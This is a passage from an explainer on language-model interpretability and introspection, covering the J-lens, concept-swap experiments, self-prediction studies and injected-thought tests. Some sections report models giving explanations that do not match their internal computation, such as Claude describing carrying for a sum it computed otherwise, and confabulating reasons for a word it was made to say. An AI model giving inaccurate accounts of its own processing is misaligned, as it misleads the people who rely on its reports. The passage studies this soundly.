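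*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

### The part of an activation that controls speech

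For each token, the J-lens gives a direction, a list of numbers that can be added to an activation to make the model more likely to say that token now or later. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some mixture of these directions could reproduce any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each mixture to a few directions, usually 25 at most, with no negative amounts. The J-space is the set of all activations that such mixtures can produce. An activation's J-space component is its closest match in this set, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

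In the first third of the network, the J-lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it lists concepts relevant to the text, and in the last few layers it switches to the next token. Even in the middle layers, the J-space component explains no more than about 10% of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the component takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

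To test whether this small component controls what the model says, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again and swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the model's activations. For example, an activation with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 unit of "Rugby" would then have 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby", with nothing else changed. After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

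This proves little by itself, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. A fairer test starts with a representation found without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model replied to a request to talk about some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space component, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swaps with each part, using target words that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

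| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the target word reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% |

The researchers made all the swaps the same size, so the table compares how strongly equal amounts of each part affect what the model says. Normally, the remainder is almost four times as large as the J-space component (variance is proportional to the square of size). In a further test, they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, and the remainder's 5% fell to zero. Its small influence on what the model says therefore came from later layers, which had copied the new concept into the J-space. The researchers found a similar pattern when they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed one.

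The same directions also represent intermediate steps that never appear in the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 prompts. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number, and that the direction for "ant" doesn't simply contain some "6".

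### Writing Spanish and naming French

If speech depends on the J-space, the next thing to find out is which skills do not. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to continue the passage, say whether it switched languages partway through, name the language, or answer a question that depended on it. In each case, the researchers swapped the language's name for another while the model read the question. For one Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French":

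| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence among the Spanish | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |

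When the model had to name the language or reason from its name, its answers followed the swap in nearly every trial across eight passages. The swap hardly affected its continuations or its detection of foreign sentences.

Each task was a separate run, so the model never wrote Spanish and called it French in the same conversation. But anyone who asked the altered model what language it was reading would conclude that it had misread the passage, even though it could still write in that language. A wrong report is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the skill.

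The J-lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates in all the tasks, including the ones that the swap didn't affect. So a concept can be ready for report while the model does a task without using it, and a J-lens list alone doesn't show which concepts the model is using. During the continuation, for example, "Spanish" appeared in the list, but the swap showed that it wasn't guiding the text.

The experiment does not show what guided the text instead. The swap affected only the question, so the model still had the original Spanish sentences in its input. It could have continued them using many small regularities of spelling, vocabulary and grammar, without relying on one internal label for the language.

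### Counting characters without a number

Researchers know much more about the mechanism behind another skill that works without report. When a model continues a document with a fixed line width, it must start a new line before any word that won't fit. The model receives tokens instead of letters, and the text doesn't state the line width, which makes the task harder.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line. The model adds up token lengths to count the characters in the current line, and represents each count as a position on a curve in its activations. Attention steps then twist this curve to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which gives an estimate of the space left. Later layers combine that estimate with the length of the next word to determine whether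 to break the line.

In the 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any of this reaches the J-space. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages and asked it to continue the text, give the number of characters in a line, or give only the first letter of that number. They also tried a swap that turned any number in the forties into the matching number in the sixties.

When the model continued one passage, it broke the line at about the right column, and the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When it had to give the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When it had to give the first letter of the count, it wrote only "F", but numbers appeared at even more positions. The swap changed these answers to 65 and "S".

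The swap did not move the line break, but this alone means little because the J-space contained no number to swap. The absence of numbers is more important. The model did this task without a label and produced one only when a question required it, whereas with the Spanish passages the label was present even though the continuation did not depend on it.

Grammar can work in the same way. In one test, the model had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. It chose "unacceptable", and the word "adjective" never appeared on the J-lens. When asked instead what part of speech would come next in the same passage, the model answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared at three positions. It followed the grammar both times, much as English speakers order their adjectives without thinking of a rule, but it loaded the grammatical term only when it needed it.

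Asking does not always work so well. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to keep track of line widths silently, 14% to 56% of the numbers that topped its J-lens lists were correct, depending on the instruction's wording.

An instruction can also change the label without changing what it describes. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and "python" rose sharply on the J-lens. They also used the part of the activation outside the J-space to measure whether the model represented the code as Python. That measure barely moved for the imagined Python but rose by several standard deviations when the model read real Python.

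### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To get a broader picture, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every position in the text, over a narrower or wider range of layers. They spared any token that was already among the ten likeliest outputs, so that the model would not fail merely because they had removed its answer. They then gave it fourteen tasks:

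| Effect of the deletion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores stayed at or near normal, even with the heaviest deletion | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; copying an answer from a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Scores fell well below those of the smaller, intact Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher; completing analogies; summarising; answering trivia questions; multi-step questions; translation; writing sonnets |
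| Scores fell much less with written reasoning than without it | School maths problems, which the model did both ways |

On multi-step questions, the heaviest deletion reduced accuracy from near perfect to near zero.

The maths results fit the rest of the evidence. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down the steps, a model has to hold 21 and then 42 internally. If it writes "21" down, later forward passes can read it, and each has only one small step to do. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written reasoning protects arithmetic because the text holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

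Deleting the J-space also left most ordinary text prediction intact. In a sample of documents, it usually changed the model's predictions much less than it did on the multi-step questions. Where it did change them, the model had often lost an inference about the text as a whole, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

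Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing, in which the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, and well-practised routines bypass it. I find this plausible, but the fourteen tasks do not establish it. In all five tasks that survived, the model could choose from a few options or copy from the text, whereas the seven that collapsed required it to produce something new. Exam questions and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but only the multiple-choice ones survived. The difference between choosing and producing can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary prose also requires the model to produce words. Translation doesn't fit well with the division between automatic and flexible processing, since a language model has presumably had plenty of practice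 at it.

The researchers admit they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic processing in a model as processing that does not need it. This would give "automatic" a precise meaning, but the claim that automatic skills run without the J-space would then be true by definition.

### Reportable results and silent procedures

A single task can have both reportable and silent parts. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depth. The researchers repeated the problem on Sonnet 4.5 and altered the steps:

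- When they replaced 21 with 63, the likeliest answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.
- When they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70, which is 63 + 7.
- The J-space also contained "doubled". When they replaced this with "tripled", the answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.
- When they replaced 4 or 17, almost nothing happened.

The same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so later layers must have been calculating with it. The last result suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space and only the sum, 21, entered it. The model therefore had 21 ready to mention, but not the process that produced it.

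This may help to explain the table lookup. A model could be able to report the difference, 7, without having any representation of "subtract the smaller number from the larger". Nobody has shown this, because Gurnee and colleagues did not test that task. The direction for "doubled" also shows that an operation can have a reportable label, at least when there is a single familiar word for it.

Line breaking has the same structure. The model can give the count on request, but giving the count doesn't explain how attention steps twist a curve to estimate the remaining space. Researchers had to study the network from outside to find that mechanism. The model's knowledge of how to break lines is tacit in the weak sense Malik describes, because an observer can state it even if the model can't.

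Much of what lies outside the J-space is bookkeeping of this sort. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to break activations down into features that each respond to some property of the text. One feature tracked the variable in a loop that counts down, and another marked the first digit of a page range in a citation. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the features in any layer lay in the J-space. A person can often describe the remaining features easily, as with these two, but no word in the vocabulary corresponds to them, and there is rarely a reason for the model to mention them.

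### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper takes its title from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed as an account of consciousness. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all those systems can read. People can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for whatever they are doing. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space serves many of the same functions, but they take no position on whether a language model has experiences.

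As part of its evidence, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that different operations can use the same J-space content. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". The paper also reports that far more of the network's components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, in places about a hundred times as many. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the J-lens directions for number words.

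Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the best-known account of how global workspace theory applies to the brain, call the discovery a landmark. They also suspect that the J-space shares a weakness of human introspection, which is that people don't always act the way they think they do, but they say the evidence for this is still limited.

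The J-space differs from the brain's workspace in several ways. The brain sustains a thought through feedback loops, whereas information in a forward pass moves only from one layer to the next. Their capacities are closer than they first seemed. People can hold only three or four items in mind, while about 25 J-lens directions are active at once, but many of those directions are probably near-synonyms that together represent one idea. In later tests, as the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

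Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that psychologists use on people, and one led to an experiment on memory over a delay. The experiment used sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, deleting the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when a long run of unrelated words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. The model learned the same simple association in both cases, so if this result holds up, whether a task depends on the J-space may be a matter of delay as well as flexibility.

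Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, but they are less sure that these representations belong to a single system, with shared mechanisms that control what gets in and what happens to it afterwards. The J-lens picks out directions with large effects on what a model says, so these directions might be widely influential even if each one works by a separate route.

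This disagreement matters for theories of consciousness, but much less for explaining why models can report some things and not others. The altered model still wrote in Spanish and named the language as French, whether the reportable representations form one system or many.

### Replications and better lenses

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only show "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a second method, which gives the model passages that lead up to a given word and averages its activations just before it. Using these directions, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, the method sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

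A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question or to its answer. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. The J-lens also relies on average effects and treats the rest of the network as a simple multiplication, so it gets less reliable the further a layer is from the output. The noise in the first third of the network could mean that those layers contain nothing reportable, or that the lens can't read them.

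Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but regards the J-lens as a rough approximation to it that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model named, and the lens worked on multilingual problems. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be because his team made mistakes or the model was weaker.

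The results on multi-step facts were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suggests that the questions may have been too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions, so swapping one partly swaps the other. On Claude, the two swaps differed in depth, which is evidence against this explanation.

The replications his team lists do not include the Spanish passages, the line breaks or the fourteen tasks, so the evidence that skills can work without report still comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

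*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes a clearer failure on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, even after the tester recalculated it with 150 texts instead of 30. One measure, how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, favours the logit lens, which is better at predicting what a model is about to say. But the J-lens also lost on a task that was supposed to suit it. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of a J-space, although the J-lens gave sensible readings on a Gemma model with only 4 billion weights. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the J-space changes with a model's size.

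Other researchers have since improved the method. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the rates are calculated so that errors spread less from layer to layer. The resulting R-lens gives clearer readings in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built this change into the J++ lens. They noticed that some positions in a text produce very noisy rates, which spoil the average. The J++ lens therefore sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. It still produces one table per layer, and it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

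Given these improvements, a concept's absence from the J-lens is weak evidence that the model could not report it. The line-break result is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the same lens found numbers in the same passages when a question required them. A better lens might still find a weakly represented number while the model is continuing the text. Researchers would then need to replace that number with another and check whether the line break moves, to show that the model uses it.

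## Does a model know anything about itself that an observer could not work out?

Suppose a language model writes a hundred answers, reads them and concludes that it tends to take risks. It may be right, but anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own choices by applying a theory that an outsider could apply too. Such a self-report is no better than an observer's guess, and it is least useful when the behaviour looks normal and its cause is hidden.

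A model's self-report is more useful if the model has what philosophers call privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack. Researchers could then learn about a model's workings by asking it instead of analysing the network. Showing that activations influence what a model writes about itself doesn't establish privileged access, because activations influence everything it writes.

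### Guessing the temperature

Programs that run language models have a setting called the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has an 88% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 0.5 but only 66% at 1.5. High temperatures therefore produce odder text. The model's input does not include the temperature setting.

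Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". It was not always right, but Comșa and Shanahan count the successes as introspection in a lightweight sense, because the report is accurate and the temperature setting caused it. They do not count Gemini's account of writing a poem, which included reading it aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and was probably imitating how poets describe their work.

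Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. An experimenter could take a sleeping person's temperature and show them the thermometer when they wake up. The person could then correctly report a fever, and the fever would have caused the report, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

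Researchers repeated the temperature test with four newer models, asking each for either a factual or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always called their temperature low after a factual sentence and high after a crazy one, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures, and no better than chance at either.

Temperature is an unfavourable case for introspection, though. The program applies it after the network has calculated its scores, so the only trace of the temperature is in the tokens already written, which anyone can read.

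### Lindsey's four criteria

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets out another strict definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* The state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
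- *Internality.* The influence does not pass through the model's own written output. This rules out the temperature reports.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model represents the state as a state before it reports it. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". It may have registered nothing about itself until the word came out.

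Lindsey's criteria concern how a model produces a report about itself, while Song and colleagues' definition concerns how the report compares with an outsider's best effort. A report can therefore meet one standard and not the other. A model might read its own activations by an internal route, but so badly that an observer would guess better. It might also predict its own answers better than any observer could without representing its own states, by using the same process that produces those answers.

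### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of what it would write to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the test prompts came from sets not used in training.

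Binder and colleagues tested whether an observer could do as well by fine-tuning a second model on the first one's behaviour, with the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% with more examples, so the gap remained.

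The models' self-predictions also reflected their less likely answers, even though the training examples gave only each model's most likely one. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect self-predictor would predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, whereas training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

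In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, so that within one forward pass a model works out that it would write "Fuji" and then takes the second letter. This would explain why the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since a story is too long to simulate in one pass. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's hints or doubts. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

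A model might also predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which were near-twins that differed only in their random starting values. They measured a model's preference between two sentences directly from its probabilities:

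preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

If a model is four times as likely to write "The cats sleep" as "The cats sleeps", the difference between their log probabilities is log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers then asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

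The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities. But on pairs where models disagreed, a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities (.25 at most) and about as strongly with a twin model's. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, also found that models had no advantage in reporting their own probabilities.

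This weakens Binder and colleagues' result, because Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, but it does not refute it. The grammar study used no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. Its questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model could answer them from textbook grammar without using its own probabilities. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with nearly identical models would be a better test.

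### Planted concepts

Lindsey changed a model's activations without changing the text it was given, so an observer could not learn of the change from that text. Like Gurnee and colleagues, he derived a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as bread, from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed the question, he added the list to its activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

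Claude Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When he left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In some failures, a concept influenced a model's words without the model reporting it. With "ocean" injected, a model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When injections were stronger, the model wrote mostly about the concept. With "vegetables" injected, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

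Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that injections might make a model say yes to anything, but they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. The second was that a model might claim a detection because doing so allows it to talk about the injected concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

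Another experiment tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, which nobody could have inferred from the conversation.

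### Other explanations of the positive results

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that detecting an injection requires special access, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a second-order representation, which is a representation about another of the model's representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing them as anything.

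In Lindsey's design, the injection is also the only unusual event, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept and its activations were left unchanged. Lindsey's basic result had held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

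These results make it doubtful that the models recognise an injection as an injection, but they don't show that the models notice nothing about themselves. A person who suddenly thinks of bread knows what they are thinking of, even if they don't know whether a smell or a hypnotist caused the thought. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine internal monitor could likewise detect the content of a state without detecting its source. They also could not run the test on Claude Opus 4.1, because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

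Singh and colleagues accept Binder and colleagues' self-simulation account, in which the model produces an answer internally in the usual way and then reads off the answer's second letter. They point out that this requires no second-order representation.

They regard Plunkett and colleagues' study, in which models reported the random weights behind their choices, as the best-controlled positive result. But like Plunkett and colleagues, they doubt that the reports required introspection, since the models may have looked up a stored description of their preferences instead of observing a decision. An observer who sees enough choices can also calculate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did to check the reports.

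Whether the model looks up the weights hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what they are, unless later training changes the model's choices but not the stored description.

Two other findings are weaker evidence of such self-knowledge. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the group as well as the model did. When they based the groups on a direction in the activations that matched no meaning in the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the larger group. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had asked models to predict how strongly they would hold a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a prompt supported Rome instead. A classifier that saw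 only the two names did at least as well as the models.

### How a planted concept reaches the answer

Singh and colleagues think that settling the question will require evidence from inside the network. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, produces the reports. They found a set of features that push the model towards answering "No" by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress this set, allowing the model to answer "Yes". These earlier features differ between concepts, but they all suppress the same "No" features.

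Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can notice a change without knowing what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that this is typical, and that models often fall back on common words when they have to name the concept.

Training has a large effect on these reports. Before its training as a chatbot, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of moderate-strength injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the trained model's activations that drives refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model's report that it notices nothing is weak evidence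 that it can't detect an injection.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that needs no judge to interpret the answers. A prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with that word's label or "none", and only its first token counts. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. Some of the results behind these averages were poor. For example, with the labels 0 to 9 in random order, Llama 3.1 8B was right in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

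An attention step consists of many heads, each of which gathers information from other positions in its own way. Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, affect whether a model reports any position, and that one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which. They tested this by copying the outputs of these heads from one run to another:

- When the gate outputs came from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads had the location.
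- When the gate outputs came from an injection at one word and the router outputs from an injection at another, the answer usually followed the router heads.

Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Their models were not reacting to just any odd word. When the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it, the models seldom picked out its position. The models were therefore detecting something more specific than general oddness, but the task favoured them. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that models had located most accurately in earlier trials, and the models never had to name them.

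### Models that report nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. He altered parts of their computation while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions and asked them whether anything had changed. Someone using their reports to tell an altered run from an unaltered one would have been right 50.07% of the time, no better than chance.

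The models contained information about whether Ferrara had altered a run. In two of them, a simple classifier detected this from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report alterations correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs. Qwen 2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration.

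A likely reason Zou and colleagues got better results is that they chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best. Model size does not explain the difference, because their smallest model had only 4 billion weights. The fine-tuned model's success shows that training can teach a model to report an internal change, but Singh and colleagues caution that such training may create a mechanism for one task without revealing a general ability.

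*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states. In human neurofeedback, a person might watch a circle that grows with a certain pattern of brain activity, and learn to enlarge it without knowing what it measures. Aoki and colleagues had a model write the same sentence 50 times and gave it a score after each attempt. The score depended on how positive the sentence appeared in the model's activations, but the model was not told this. Since the words were fixed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations.

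The activations became more positive over the session, but this also happened when the researchers rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Across four models and three kinds of sentence, Aoki and colleagues found only small and inconsistent signs of control. This undercuts an earlier claim by Ji-An and colleagues, whose models could choose their own words and so could raise a "moral" score by writing about kind acts. The finding is weaker evidence about self-reports, since a model might be able to report a state without being able to change it on demand.

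### From a concept to a procedure

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, concludes that special access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The evidence comes from short answers that a model can simulate, preferences it has learned, and changes that researchers planted in its activations. None of these requires a model to describe how it does something. For example, a model can correctly predict that the second letter of its answer would be "u" without explaining why it would write "Fuji".

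A planted concept is also unusually easy to put into words. Lindsey made the pattern for bread from the model's own reaction to the word "bread", so the model already had a word for it. The unstated subtraction in Ryd and colleagues' table lookup is harder to describe. Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic tests suggested that a model may be able to report a result but not the step that produced it.

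Testing whether a model has special access to its own procedure would require a different comparison. Researchers could train a model on the table lookup and give an untrained twin the same tables, questions and answers to study. If the trained model named the subtraction more often than its twin, its description would include information that could not be had from its behaviour alone.

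## Do a model's explanations match what produced its answers?

A model's account of its own procedure is easiest to check when researchers have already worked out that procedure from the network, as they have for small sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 in one forward pass, without writing any steps, and answer 95. When asked how, it describes the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Anthropic traced the calculation and found that the model had used a different method.

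### Two routes to 95

The model works on the sum along two paths at the same time.

Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers being added, one to numbers near 36 and another to numbers near 60. Together they activate a feature for sums near 92.

Other features respond only to the numbers' last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and the model has memorised that such a sum ends in 5.

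Later layers combine the two results. The rough estimate of 92 doesn't have to be exact, because 95 is the nearest number that ends in 5. Nothing in the traced calculation corresponds to carrying a 1.

The feature for "a 6 and a 9" works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. For example, the model uses it to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

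In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models, all mid-sized, that represent numbers as points along a spiral called a helix. They propose that these models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

Claude's false explanation would pass most checks. Carrying gives the right answer to every sum, and a child could learn addition from the explanation. Even a mistake might seem to confirm it. If the rough estimate had come out as 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. Researchers can tell the two methods apart only by looking inside the network. Even then, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model might also do something like carrying that the researchers missed.

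The model probably described carrying because that is how people explain addition in its training text, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave the usual reasons for choosing stockings. The model also gave its answer before its explanation. If it had written out the long addition first, those steps would have been part of the calculation, so explanations written after an answer and reasoning written before it need separate tests.

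### What would have changed the answer

Tracing a network is too slow for most decisions, so researchers usually compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. This is easy to do with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have made the risk low, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have. The doctor can check this by describing the same patient with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

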